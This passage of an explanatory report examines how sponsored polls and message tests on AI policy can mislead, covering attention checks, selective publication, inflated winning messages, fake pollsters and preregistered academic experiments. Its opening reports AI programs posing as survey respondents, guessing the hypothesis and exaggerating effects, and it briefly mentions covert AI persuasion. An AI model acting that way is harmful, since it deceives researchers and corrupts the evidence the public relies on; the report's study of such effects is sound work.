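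AI programs that answer surveys can instead exaggerate a message's effect. Westwood tested the program in an experiment on whether Americans are more willing to attack a non-democracy than a democracy, which Mummolo and Peterson had also repeated. The program guessed the hypothesis in at least 84% of trials. Its support for an attack was 34 points higher when the target wasn't a democracy, compared with about 10 points higher among Mummolo and Peterson's human respondents. In an experiment on welfare, the program exaggerated the effect by only 3 points.

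If such programs made up 5% of a sample, they would add about 1.2 points to the effect in the first experiment and less than 0.2 in the second. That is too little to explain a result like Teneo's 11 points, but it could matter for effects as small as the 1.3 points in AI Impacts' survey.

### What to do with people who fail attention checks

A pollster can exclude people who fail an attention check, give their answers less weight, or publish the results both with and without them. The choice can change the headline figure. In this invented example, 18% of respondents fail. A proposal has the support of 70% of those who pass and 90% of those who fail:

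| Treatment of people who failed | Overall support |
|---|---|
| Full weight | 74% |
| Half weight | 72% |
| Excluded | 70% |

In its June 2026 survey, the AI Policy Institute gave less weight to respondents who failed attention checks. The institute says in its toplines that respondents were "weighted by whether they passed attention checks", but it doesn't describe the checks or give the number who failed or the size of the reduction. Readers can't tell whether the weighting changed the results by a fraction of a point or by several points.

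Down-weighting people who fail a check can be reasonable, because some of them are sincere and just misread it. But if half of those who failed were sincere, giving everyone who failed half weight would still halve the influence of the sincere answers and leave the careless ones with half of theirs. Down-weighting also gives full weight to any AI program that passes.

The institute's largest leads don't depend on this choice. Suppose 10% of its respondents still answered at random after the weighting. On the question where guardrails beat no regulation by 78% to 8%, a third of them would have picked each option, including "not sure". The true result would then be about 83% to 5%, so the random answers would have slightly weakened the institute's case. If the same 10% had instead agreed with every statement, true support for an "off switch" would be about 84%, not the reported 86%.

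The best option is to publish the results both with and without the doubtful respondents. This takes the sponsor little extra work, shows readers how much the results depend on those respondents, and prevents the sponsor from quietly choosing the more flattering version.

Pollsters shouldn't judge a method of removing suspicious respondents by whether the new result looks right. Before any removals, Mercer's sample split evenly between Donald Trump and Kamala Harris at 48% each, close to the actual result. Three removal methods gave Harris leads of 3, 6 and 7 points. The sample had too many Harris voters, but bogus respondents had hidden this by claiming to have voted for Trump. Mercer suggests that bogus respondents choose the winner, since similar respondents favoured Joe Biden when Pew asked about the 2020 election.

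One of those methods kept only people Mercer could find in a commercial database of registered voters. This removed 64% of the sample and made the data worse. The share who said yes to at least 10 questions rose from 7% to 12%, mainly because many sincere people wouldn't give their name and address. Removing people who failed the trap questions reduced that share to 1%.

### When and whom to check

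In an experiment, attention checks should come before the message. A check placed afterwards can create a false effect, because the message may influence who passes. Suppose half the sample is interested in AI and half isn't, and a long warning changes nobody's opinion but bores the uninterested half:

| | Support AI rules | Pass the check, control group | Pass the check, message group |
|---|---|---|---|
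| Interested in AI | 70% | 90% | 90% |
| Not interested | 40% | 90% | 60% |

Among those who pass, support is 55% in the control group and 58% in the message group. The 3-point difference comes entirely from excluding more uninterested people from one group. Random assignment made the two groups alike, and the exclusions made them different. Excluding people who fail a question about what the message said causes the same problem, because the control group never saw the message. Sponsors can still ask such a question to find out how many people took in the message, as long as they don't use it to exclude anyone.

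Even an early check can remove the wrong people. A commercial screening system that Mercer tested, which includes a written question, flagged people with a high school education or less 13 percentage points more often than college graduates. Some of them may have been sincere respondents who write little or read slowly. The trap questions about impossible claims instead flagged college graduates most often, perhaps because bogus respondents claim degrees to qualify for more surveys.

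Westwood warns that harder checks designed to catch AI could also exclude people with less education and those whose first language isn't English. Tchernichovski and Jacoby raise a similar concern about biometric identity checks, which undocumented workers and political minorities may refuse. Weighting by education won't fix the exclusion of weak readers if a warning about AI affects them differently from the people who passed. A short, plainly worded check reduces the risk, and publishing the pass rate for each education group shows who is missing.

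## Which results sponsors publish

A sponsor can ask fair questions, find good respondents and remove the careless ones, and still mislead people by choosing what to publish. It decides which questions to ask, which studies to release, which results to headline and which subgroups to mention, and each decision filters what the public sees. If the sponsor publishes full toplines, meaning the list of a poll's questions with overall percentages, outsiders can check some of these decisions but not others:

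| The sponsor chooses | With full toplines, readers can see | Still hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Which questions to ask | The wording of every listed question | Questions it drafted and dropped, or asked and left off the list |
| Which studies to release | Nothing about other studies | Polls and message tests it never published |
| Which results to headline | Weaker results elsewhere in the same survey | Results for unlisted questions |
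| Which subgroups to mention | Nothing, unless it adds a breakdown by group | How many other groups it looked at |

A sponsor's choice of headline is the easiest to check. ITIF could accuse Blue Rose of leading with an alarming figure because Blue Rose had also published the milder one. Omitted questions are harder to notice. YouGov's *Party Handling of Issues*, a poll of 1,081 people, states that it leaves out 70 questions. Such omissions are usually innocent, because polling firms often put several clients' questions into one survey. But a sponsor could also drop questions that produced unfavorable results, and without a count like YouGov's, readers would not know that any were missing.

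Unreleased studies are the hardest to detect. In an earlier release, *Voters Prefer AI Regulation that Mandates Safety Measures Over Industry Self-Regulation*, the AI Policy Institute said its core mission was "to demonstrate that the general public has valid concerns about the future of AI". An organisation with that mission has little reason to publish a poll in which the public seems unconcerned. This doesn't mean that the institute has ever withheld one, and readers couldn't tell from published toplines, because only preregistration would reveal a missing poll.

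Withholding repeats of the same poll does limited damage. The institute reported a 4.2-point margin of error for its June 2026 survey. If it had run that survey five times and released only the most favourable result, it would have overstated support by about 2.5 points on average. Withholding a poll on a different question could hide much more.

### How picking a winner inflates it

Message tests have an extra problem, because their whole purpose is to find a winner. Suppose a sponsor runs a randomised experiment on 18 messages, as many as the Seismic Foundation ranked, and all 18 are equally persuasive. With about 625 people per message, each estimate has a standard error of 2 points. Some messages will happen to reach friendlier people than others. The highest of 18 random draws from a bell curve is on average 1.82 standard errors above the middle, so:

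expected lead of the "best" message = 1.82 × 2 ≈ 3.6 points above average

If the sponsor publishes only the winner, it will announce a lead that doesn't exist, without having done anything dishonest.

Tests of statistical significance don't solve this. At the usual 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive in 18 independent tests is 1 − 0.95¹⁸, or 60%. Half of false positives make a message appear to backfire, so the chance of at least one false success is about 37%. Tests of messages that share a control group aren't fully independent, which changes these figures somewhat. The standard correction for 18 tests would require a *p* below about 0.003.

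The best remedy is to test the winning message again on new respondents. Its lead came partly from who happened to see it, and asking the same people again would repeat that luck. A new sample is as likely to understate the message's true lead as to overstate it. In this example, the lead would shrink to about zero.

If the messages really do differ, some of the lead will survive. How much depends on the size of the true differences. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence on that. It analyses every advertising experiment that US campaigns ran on the testing platform Swayable in 2018 and 2020, covering 146 experiments, 617 advertisements, 51 Democratic or left-leaning campaigns and more than 500,000 respondents. Several of the researchers worked for Swayable, but the company agreed to let the team publish whatever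 they concluded, and the campaigns couldn't withhold poor results.

The first two columns of figures below come from Hewitt and colleagues, with the spread for 2018 corrected in their *Errata for How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*. The last two apply that spread to the example of 18 messages, assuming that true effects also follow a bell curve:

| Elections | Average effect on vote choice | True spread between ads (standard deviation) | Winner's apparent lead over the average | Winner's likely true lead |
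|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018, below presidential level | 2.3 points | 1.4 points | 4.4 points | 1.5 points |
| 2020, below presidential level | 1.2 points | 0.5 points | 3.8 points | 0.2 points |
| 2020, presidential | 0.8 points | 0.3 points | 3.7 points | 0.1 points |

The apparent leads are nearly the same in all three rows, but the true leads differ more than tenfold. A sponsor can't tell from a single test which row applies.

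Messages about AI may differ more than these advertisements do, since most people hold firmer views about parties than about AI. Teneo's experiment fits that, with the public services argument scoring 6.6 points above the average of the five arguments tested. If all five had been equally good, chance would typically have put the best one about 3.2 points above the average. Luck is unlikely to explain all of that lead, though a retest would probably find a smaller one.

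A retest should also be recent. Hewitt and colleagues found that features that predicted stronger advertisements in 2018 often did not in 2020, so an AI slogan that tested best last year may no longer do so.

### What happens to disappointing results

To measure selective publication, researchers need a list of every study run, published or not. Such a list exists for Time-sharing Experiments in the Social Sciences, a US programme that reviews academics' proposals and runs the best ones on nationally representative samples. In *Publication Bias in the Social Sciences*, Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits traced 221 of its survey experiments from 2002 to 2012. Academics published about 60% of the studies whose results strongly supported their hypotheses, 50% of those with mixed results and 20% of those with null results, in which most of the hypotheses failed.

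Null results went unpublished mainly because researchers didn't write them up, rather than because journals rejected them. The researchers never wrote up 65% of the null results, and among the studies they did write up, stronger results were not significantly more likely to be published. Of 26 researchers who explained why they had written nothing, 15 believed that null results had no chance of publication. Two had later published papers supporting their original hypotheses, using smaller and less representative samples.

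Published papers also leave out parts of their experiments. A follow-up study, *Underreporting in political science survey experiments* (Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits, 2015), compared papers from the same programme with the original questionnaires. About 30% of the papers reported fewer experimental conditions than the questionnaire contained, and roughly 60% reported fewer outcomes.

Election polls provide the best evidence on sponsors with a stake in the result, because the polls can be checked against the vote. Silver's *Why you should mostly ignore "internal polls"* reports that polls released by presidential campaigns favour the campaign's own candidate by about 3 points on average, and somewhat more in lower-level races. CNN (2020) cited an estimate of four points or more from the polling website FiveThirtyEight.

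Selective release only partly explains why the polls that sponsors publish tend to favour them. Campaigns poll constantly and can share only the weeks that look good. But after the 2012 election a reporter obtained Mitt Romney's internal polls, and they had overstated his standing by almost 5 points. Public polls had overstated it too, though by less. Silver suggests that campaign pollsters also have an incentive to please the boss, so a sponsor may sincerely believe its own skewed figures.

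Some misses are far larger than the averages. In an August 2026 Democratic primary in Hawaii, the challenger's internal polls leaked two days before the vote (Washington Monthly, 2026). The later poll had the challenger 7 points ahead, but the incumbent won by 21.

But a sponsor's poll is sometimes the better one. David Crowley narrowly won Wisconsin's Democratic primary for governor (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026), although independent polls had his opponent ahead by 22 and 25 points. His campaign had published a poll that first showed him losing by nearly 20 points. The pollster then gave respondents information about the two main candidates, asked again and adjusted the sample to include more older voters, which produced a tie. These changes looked like special pleading, and one result can't show whether they were sound or the pollster was just lucky.

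Polls that lean toward a sponsor's side can still be right. In the last weeks of the 2024 presidential campaign, Republican-aligned pollsters released 37 polls of swing states, and Donald Trump led in 30 of them, according to a New York Times analysis carried by The Spokesman-Review. He led in only about half of the nonpartisan polls, but went on to win every swing state.

Nobody appears to have measured selective publication in AI polls or AI message tests. There is no list of the studies that sponsors have run, and no election result to check their figures against. Selection is probably at least as strong as it is among academics, since an advocacy group loses more by publishing a null result. But that is a guess, as is any correction of 3 or 4 points borrowed from election polls. Such a correction would barely change a result like 81% to 8%. When an AI poll shows a lead that large, the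 sponsor's choice of which question to put in the headline matters more than the correction.

### Three summaries and the questions behind them

Three sponsors on different sides of the AI debate have published both a summary of a poll and its toplines (the questions with overall percentages), so readers can run the same checks on each. The AI Policy Institute's *Battleground Voters Want AI Guardrails* announces the results of two polls from early 2026. Its *Generic Toplines* gives the full results for one of them, a survey of 2,830 likely voters in ten competitive House districts. The Future of Life Institute surveyed 1,004 likely voters that February and published a summary, *Americans Overwhelmingly Support Pro-Human Principles on AI* (2026), and toplines, *AI Principles*. The third sponsor, the California Chamber of Commerce, is on the industry side and polled on SB 1047 in 2024.

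| | AI Policy Institute | Future of Life Institute | Chamber of Commerce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim in the summary | Voters "overwhelmingly" favour federal oversight of AI | More than eight in ten back human oversight, reject fast-and-loose development and want companies held accountable | Voters "express great concern" that such laws may hamper innovation and hurt jobs |
| Closest results | 81% prefer guardrails, 8% no regulation | 83% to 85%, 80%, and 71% to 77% respectively | None |
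| A result that complicates it | 50% support export controls on AI, 23% oppose | 24% unsure about prohibiting superintelligence | 26% neither supported nor opposed the bill |

The AI Policy Institute's claim is largely right, but the institute cites the wrong question to support it. The guardrails option in the 81% result doesn't mention the federal government. The institute's release left out a question that fits the claim better, in which 76% supported a bill in Congress to require safety tests before companies release powerful AI and 10% opposed it.

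The institute also reported that 69% of these voters put keeping powerful AI out of enemy hands ahead of giving developers freedom to innovate. It didn't mention that only half supported export controls, a policy for doing so, after reading arguments on both sides. It also left out the closer result on whether states should be able to regulate AI alongside the federal government (49% to 37%). But it left out a result that would have helped its case, too. To show that voters worry about AI, it quoted the 55% who were more concerned than excited in its Senate poll, rather than the 65% in its House poll.

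The Future of Life Institute's "more than eight in ten" is accurate only for human oversight. Results from six pairs of opposing statements ranged from 69% to 80%. The highest, the 80% who rejected fast development, came from the last pair, which combined ideas from the other five and so offered almost everyone something to like.

The summary reports that 69% supported prohibiting superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, until scientists agree that it is safe, and that 9% were against. Readers could work out that over a fifth took neither side, but they would need the toplines to learn that only 45% agreed strongly. By comparison, 69% agreed strongly that there should be a way to shut down powerful AI quickly. The institute also left out some weaker results, but the lowest, at 66% and 67%, would hardly have changed readers' impression.

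The Chamber's summary has the most serious fault because no figure supports its claim, whereas readers can correct the other two summaries from the toplines. Still, one poll from 2024 is weak evidence about industry sponsors in general.

### How the results reach the public

Some sponsors give their results to a news outlet first. In September 2026, a new organisation launched by Alex Bores, a New York politician whom the AI industry had campaigned against, shared a poll of 1,502 registered voters with the news site Semafor. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) led with the finding that voters in both parties want the public, not Silicon Valley billionaires, to decide AI's future. Gold also reported near the top that AI came last among 13 issues voters cared about, so coverage of an exclusive can still be critical, but the poll's critics see it only after the first story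 has appeared. The Chamber gained the same advantage when its percentages reached Politico's newsletter before the full results were public.

Other sponsors write press releases, and one survey can supply several. The AI Policy Institute's main report on its June 2026 survey led with the 86% who want an "off switch". The institute also issued a press release, *Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached*, based on the same 1,007 people. Someone who saw both headlines could easily think they came from two polls. The release repeats the institute's misleading claim that large majorities in both parties would accept a local data centre with guardrails.

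Allied groups then pass the results on. In July 2024 the Future of Life Institute published the AI Policy Institute's first SB 1047 poll under the title *Poll Shows Broad Popularity of CA SB1047 to Regulate AI* (2024), with links to the full results. It highlighted that 64% of respondents who worked in the tech industry supported the bill and 17% opposed it, but didn't say how many such respondents there were. If they made up a tenth of the 1,000 respondents, the margin of error for their support would be at least 9 points, so tech workers may have been no more likely to support the bill than voters overall, 59% of whom supported it.

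Choosing among subgroups inflates results just as choosing among messages does. If a sponsor compared samples of 100 people from each of 20 groups with the same overall level of support, the highest result would typically be about 9 points above average. In this case the sponsor probably chose the group more for its political value, since the bill's opponents claimed to speak for the tech industry.

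The institute's executive director, Anthony Aguirre, added that the poll confirmed that efforts to discredit such measures had little effect. A single poll can't show that, because nobody knows what support would have been without those efforts.

Polls by allied groups may also be less independent than they look. The Future of Life Institute's 2026 toplines and the AI Policy Institute's toplines describe their samples, weighting and attention checks in almost identical words. The two groups probably used the same polling operation, so agreement between their results is weak evidence that either sample resembles the public.

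### Polls that nobody conducted

Journalists and poll aggregators (websites that collect and average polls) could in principle stop bad polls from spreading. In October 2026 a firm called Wedgewood Polls admitted that it had invented almost all of its election polls, supposedly as an experiment on media scrutiny. *Another fraudulent pollster is out of business* (Clement, 2026) reports that more than a dozen of them had appeared on aggregators, including those of The New York Times and FiftyPlusOne.

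The aggregators had made some checks on Wedgewood. Greenwood (2026) reports in *'It's Misinformation': Another Fake Pollster Riles the Political World* that The New York Times had asked who the pollsters were, how they found and weighted respondents, and who paid. In *FiftyPlusOne just caught a pollster faking data*, Radcliffe, Morris and Burton (2026) write that they had confirmed one founder's polling experience and reviewed the firm's methods. Wedgewood later sent them raw data, which was fake. But most of these checks relied on the firm's own answers, and for months none established that it had interviewed anyone. Mallory McMorrow, a candidate in Michigan, said her fundraising "dried up" after a Wedgewood poll put her in single digits.

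Toplines wouldn't have exposed the fraud either. An earlier firm, Research 2000, supplied toplines, a description of its methods and a sample questionnaire for polls it had made up, according to the University of Michigan's Center for Political Studies. There is no sign that groups campaigning on AI invent their polls. But full disclosure helps readers only if the interviews took place, and journalists can't check an AI poll against an election result.

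### Why sponsors keep tests private

Most campaign tests never become public, often for ordinary reasons. A campaign that publishes a test shows its opponents which argument to prepare for. Silver also notes that campaigns run message tests to learn whether an argument helps or hurts, not to estimate how many people hold a view, so the overall percentages may mean little to anyone else. Swayable's *Six insights for building winning campaigns in 2026* states that the firm ran tests for the overwhelming majority of congressional campaigns in battleground districts in 2025. Hewitt and colleagues found that advertisements are commonly 50% more or less persuasive than average, and their simulations suggest that campaigns should spend over 10% of their media budgets on testing. An AI safety group or a technology company that tests its advertisements in private is spending its money sensibly. It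 misleads people only if it publishes a selection of the results as evidence about the public.

Sponsors that publish more expose themselves to more criticism. The AI Policy Institute links to full toplines and crosstabs (tables that break down the answers by group), and the Future of Life Institute links to its toplines. Readers can see the weaknesses in these groups' summaries only because the groups published those results. A group that issued only a press release would deserve less trust, even though it would look better because readers couldn't check its summary.

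Sponsors can compromise between secrecy and full disclosure. Swayable's contracts with campaigns allowed it to share their results with academics afterwards, and AI groups could agree to the same once a campaign is over. A sponsor that wants to keep its messages secret can at least publish how many it tested, so that readers can judge how much of the top score may be due to chance. With a standard error of 2 points, the higher-scoring of two equally good messages can be expected to land about 1.1 points above their average by chance, and the highest-scoring of 18 about 3.6 points above.

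## How academic experiments differ: preregistration, peer review and open data

Academic researchers face the same temptations as sponsors. Their main defence is preregistration: posting a dated plan on a public website before collecting any data. A good plan states the hypotheses, the sample size, the rules for excluding people, the outcomes and the analysis. For example, a plan for testing a warning about job losses might commit the researchers to recruiting 800 people and dropping anyone who fails an attention check at the start. They would then give half of the rest the warning and half an article about gardening, and compare the two groups' support for one named bill.

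Each commitment rules out a way of getting a flattering result. Setting the stopping point in advance prevents researchers from checking the results after every 200 respondents and stopping as soon as they look significant. Within five such checks, the chance of a false positive is about 14%, instead of the intended 5%. Naming the outcome in advance stops researchers from asking ten questions and presenting the best result as the one they set out to test. A public plan also shows that a study was planned, even if it never appears.

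Preregistration does not fix a slanted question or a poor sample. The California Chamber of Commerce's question on SB 1047 would have been just as unfair if the group had preregistered it.

Peer review happens after the study is finished, when a journal sends the paper to outside experts, who can ask for changes or advise the editor to reject it. By then it is too late to rewrite a question or recruit better respondents, and reviewers rarely rerun the analysis. Open data lets anyone rerun it or try a different comparison, although a data file can be fake, as Wedgewood Polls' was.

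AAPOR's disclosure rules apply mainly to polls. AAPOR asks pollsters to publish who paid, the exact questions, how they found respondents, the dates, the sample size and the weighting. The AI Policy Institute gives most of this in its *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026). Disclosure helps readers spot a slanted question but doesn't prevent one. AAPOR also doesn't ask for a plan made in advance or a list of unreleased polls.

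### The Zurich experiments on extinction headlines

Some critics complain that talk of AI wiping out humanity distracts people from harms that are already happening, such as biased decisions and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this claim in three preregistered experiments with 10,800 people recruited through Prolific. They surveyed 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

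The researchers randomly assigned people to read either nothing or five headlines with opening lines about catastrophic risks, present harms or benefits. They used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times, so that the groups would differ in content but not style. By June, respondents were rating whether AI could cause each kind of outcome, how likely it was within ten years, and how significant its impact would be.

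The table shows the effect of the catastrophe headlines compared with the control group. If the headlines distracted people, the last three rows should be negative.

| Rating | First measured (February or May) | Repeated in June |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe (1–5) | +0.28 (adjusted *p* below 0.01) | +0.25 (0.01) |
| AI's capability to cause present harms (1–5) | +0.18 (below 0.01) | +0.12 (0.22) |
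| Likelihood of present harms (1–10) | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
| Impact of present harms (1–10) | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

The adjustment for multiple tests matters because Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses. Even if all of them were false, three or four would typically pass the usual 5% threshold by chance.

The fall of 0.42 points in May is the only evidence of distraction. Without the adjustment it would have looked strong, and a group that stopped there could have announced that extinction warnings make people take present harms less seriously. The June experiment found no such fall. Chance doesn't easily explain the whole difference between the two results, but the May sample included Britons, and each person in it rated one statement of each kind instead of all of them. The June result is compatible with a fall of up to about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale,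 so the title's claim that warnings "do not distract" is slightly too firm, but a large distraction is unlikely.

The capability question in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments had a flaw that was not caught in preregistration or peer review. Respondents rated how likely it was that AI would "cause or be capable of causing" each problem, which is two questions in one. Hoes and Gilardi noticed this after their first experiment and added separate measures, but their most consistent effect still comes from the original combined question.

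The control group also read nothing about AI, so the other groups' answers may have differed simply because they had AI on their minds. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) used a better comparison text, a WIRED article about AI that doesn't mention existential risk, though its participants were AI experts. Hoes and Gilardi also measured whether people signed a petition for responsible AI development, the outcome that would interest a campaign most, but they don't give the result in the main article.

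The University of Zurich's press release exaggerates the findings in its headline, *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*. None of the three ratings measured alarm. Respondents thought present harms were more likely than catastrophe and about equally significant, but someone could hold both views and still find catastrophe more frightening. The journal article's abstract exaggerates in the same way, describing respondents as "much more concerned" with immediate risks.

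### A preregistered plan that needed changing

Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, tested messages about AI's environmental effects on Americans recruited through Prolific. They chose their sample size with a standard calculation:

people per group ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*²

Here *d* is the smallest effect worth detecting, in standard deviations. The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance threshold, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size. With a *d* of 0.2, the formula gives 392 people per group, and the researchers' software gave 394. They had five groups and expected to exclude up to 15% of people, so they aimed for about 2,320. They recruited 2,300 and kept 2,142.

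The control group read nothing. Two groups read that AI could cut energy use in US buildings by about 8% by 2050. Two others read that adding AI to every Google search would use as much electricity as Ireland. Each message cited either a scientist or a news report, which made almost no difference. The researchers measured answers on scales from −100 to +100:

| | Control average | Effect of positive text | Effect of negative text |
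|---|---|---|---|
| AI's impact on the environment | 8.5 | +20.5 | −29.4 |
| AI's impact on humanity | 32.8 | +1.8 | −10.5 |
| Support for stricter environmental rules for AI companies | 41.7 | −4.2 | +5.4 |
| Support for subsidies for AI-enabled heating and cooling | 6.7 | +15.4 | −6.3 |

The negative text changed the belief it addressed by 29 points but raised support for stricter rules by only 5. A campaign that measured only the belief would badly overestimate how much the message could increase support for a bill.

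Even the 5-point effect is statistically significant only on a one-sided test, which looks for an effect in just the predicted direction. Brodeur and colleagues used that test and got a *p* of 0.027, while the usual two-sided test gives 0.053. Their choice is legitimate because they had preregistered the direction, but switching to a one-sided test after seeing the results would have been cheating. The positive text's effect on support for rules wasn't significant even on the one-sided test, yet the abstract lists it as a finding.

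Their plan also contained a mistake, a rule excluding anyone who couldn't identify the study's two topics, the environment and AI, at the end of the survey. People in the control group were more likely to answer "employment" instead of "environment", and readers of the news versions often chose "media bias", so the rule would have removed different kinds of people from different groups. This is the usual problem with a check placed after the message. The researchers instead accepted those answers from everyone, which kept 111 more people, and published the results both ways. A sponsor without a public plan could have changed the rule without disclosing it. The main findings held under both rules, but some weaker ones, including the negative text's effects on support for subsidies and on how people expected AI to affect their own lives, lost significance under the original one.

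### Public preferences on AI governance

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the UK and the US in December 2025. It used a conjoint experiment, in which respondents choose between proposals whose features vary at random. Each person compared nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI. Each proposal aimed at safety or innovation, came from governments or technology firms, and applied nationally or internationally.

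Aiming at safety raised a proposal's chance of being chosen by about 12.5 points. The other two features each made a difference of about 3 points. The 12.5 points understate the preference for safety, because in three-sevenths of the pairs both proposals had the same aim. In the other four-sevenths:

safety's share = 50% + (12.5 / 2) ÷ (4/7) ≈ 61%

The same calculation gives 65% in the US, 69% in the UK and 51% in China.

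Preregistration makes it easier to see which conclusions the researchers had planned to test. Lundgren and Tallberg had predicted that left-leaning people would favor government regulation more, but they report limited evidence for this. They also label three analyses as exploratory, meaning they hadn't planned them. One of these analyses estimates support for complete regulatory models, and they rely on it for part of their broadest claim, that major powers' approaches don't match what the public wants.

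The design can't show how many people want regulation, because every proposal was a form of regulation and none mentioned a cost. A separate question asked whether AI requires regulation, but its agree/disagree format tends to inflate agreement. About 39% of respondents failed a demanding attention check, but the results were slightly stronger among those who passed.

Some of the national samples are also much less precise than they look. The weights for the 2,060 Indian respondents have a standard deviation of 2.39, so the design effect is about 1 + 2.39², or 6.7. That makes the sample about as precise as a simple random sample of 307 people.

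### Other experiments with catastrophic warnings

Preregistered tests of catastrophic warnings on the general public seem to be rare, though some preregistered studies test more positive messages. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026), for instance, reports two experiments in which messages about scientific consensus raised support for AI.

The study closest to a campaign's own questions is an Oxford master's dissertation, which its author, Johanna, summarised in *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?* She randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to one of three articles about AI catastrophe, with a fearful, hopeful or mixed tone. The fearful article raised the share who rated the existential risk as extremely high from 2% to 9%. All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI. Average support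 was highest with the hopeful article, but the differences between the articles weren't significant. An automated summary on the forum where she posted the study nevertheless included the claim that a hopeful appeal "creates greater support for AI regulation".

Johanna acknowledges that she tested "too many things without robust hypotheses". Preregistration would have required her to choose what to test in advance. A reader from the Existential Risk Observatory also pointed out that she used only one article for each tone, so something other than tone could explain the results.

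Hou and colleagues randomly assigned people to groups, but they compared the answers of the 97 people who read about catastrophe before and after reading, not with those of the other groups. This makes the shift they found weaker evidence than the random assignment suggests. Readers became much more negative about AI's impact on society and less confident in safety testing, but the questions about testing were different before and after, which may explain part of the drop in confidence. The result on loss of control, the subject closest to the warnings, was inconclusive.

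Hou and colleagues released their data, so anyone can compare those 97 people with the 718 who read neutral articles about AI and answered the same questions. That comparison would be a much better test.

### Academic and sponsored tests side by side

The table compares these studies with four tests by sponsors. A question mark means "not established".

| Study | Random assignment | Control group | Preregistered | Full wording | Data released | Outside review | Funder or sponsor named |
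|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoes and Gilardi | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Journal | ? |
| Brodeur and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Code; data ? | Discussion paper | Yes |
| Lundgren and Tallberg | Yes | Not needed | Yes | Yes | ? | Preprint | ? |
| Hou and colleagues | Yes | Not used for warnings | ? | Yes | Yes | Preprint | Yes |
| Johanna | Yes | Yes | ? | Yes | On request | Dissertation | Yes |
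| Kestin and Soares | No | No | ? | Yes | ? | Preprint | ? |
| Trippenbach and colleagues | Of messages shown | No | ? | ? | ? | Preprint | Yes |
| AIPI, June 2026 | None shown | No | ? | Yes | Tables only | ? | Yes |
| Teneo | Yes | Yes | ? | Yes | Tables only | ? | Yes |
| Engagious | No | No | ? | ? | No | ? | No |

An academic format doesn't guarantee a well-designed test. Kestin and Soares's paper has an abstract, statistical tests and a section on limitations, but it has no control group, and Teneo's test was better designed. The clearest difference between the academic studies and the sponsored tests is preregistration. Three of the academic studies were preregistered, and none of the sponsors mentions doing this.

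Only the Zurich study has clearly passed a journal's peer review. A preprint is a paper that researchers post online themselves, which doesn't require peer review. The Centre for Future Generations, in *AI risk communication for public mobilization*, describes the Seismic preprint it co-wrote as "published on arXiv". That is accurate, but it may mislead readers who don't know that arXiv's moderators only screen papers and don't check their methods as a journal's reviewers would.

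### Whether the two kinds of study disagree

Academic and sponsored tests produced broadly similar results on near-term harms and extinction. The Zurich respondents thought present harms were more likely than catastrophe. Extinction also ranked below nearer harms in the tests by the Seismic Foundation and Social Change Lab.

Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that existential risk is an ineffective theme. Hoes and Gilardi found that headlines about it made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, without consistently reducing their concern about anything else. Differences in design explain most of this disagreement. Seismic's MaxDiff format made respondents choose between themes, while Hoes and Gilardi had respondents rate each risk separately and compared them with a control group. Neither study settles whether messages about existential risk move people to act.

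On regulation, most Americans lean towards safety in both kinds of study, but the academic margin is smaller. Americans chose safety over innovation by about 65% to 35% in Lundgren and Tallberg's contested pairs, while the AI Policy Institute found 78% to 8% for guardrails over no regulation. Again, the options offered matter, because Lundgren and Tallberg's respondents chose between two kinds of rules and could not answer "not sure".

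### What academics do badly

Academic results often arrive too late for a campaign to use. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) used a survey from 2023. The Zurich team finished its last experiment in June 2024 and published in April 2025. Engagious, by contrast, held its last focus group on August 20, 2026 and published its findings in September, in time for a campaign deciding what to broadcast in October. Working this quickly also let Engagious use the Hugging Face incident in its script while it was still news to most participants.

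Practitioners can also argue that they test what they will use. A campaign can show people its finished advertisement, whereas the Zurich participants read headlines rewritten by a chatbot. The texts compared in an academic experiment can also differ in ways the researchers didn't intend. In the environmental experiment, the positive text was about buildings and the negative one was about AI in general, so comparing their effects doesn't show whether good or bad news is more persuasive.

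Tests of both kinds also usually measure opinion in a single sitting. One exception is the field experiment in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026). Covert persuasion by AI is very different from an open warning about AI, but the result is a good reason not to assume that an effect measured in one sitting will carry over to everyday life.

Academics also depend on the same kinds of respondents as sponsors. The Zurich and environmental experiments both used Prolific, and Lundgren and Tallberg used the commercial panel company Dynata. Academic careers reward striking results. In the US programme that tracked every experiment, academics published strong results three times as often as null ones.

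Some researchers also have a direct interest in the results. Soares co-wrote both the book the Harvard talk promoted and the study that measured the talk's effect. Johanna's funding came from Lightspeed Grants, a programme with roots in the AI safety community. Readers should treat such interests the same way they would treat a sponsor's, though neither fact makes the results wrong.

### Improvements a campaign could afford

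The practitioners' case for speed is a good argument against waiting for peer review, but not against preregistration. Hoes and Gilardi ran three preregistered experiments in under five months, revising their measures along the way, and publication took another ten months. A useful plan for a message test fits on one page. The Open Science Framework, a website used by both Brodeur and colleagues and Lundgren and Tallberg, hosts plans for free and lets researchers keep them private for up to four years, so a campaign can register its plan without revealing its messages to opponents before it runs them.

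A sponsor can also build a retest into its existing budget by holding back part of the sample. Suppose it can afford 3,000 respondents and has five messages to compare with a control group:

| | All at once | With a holdout |
|---|---|---|
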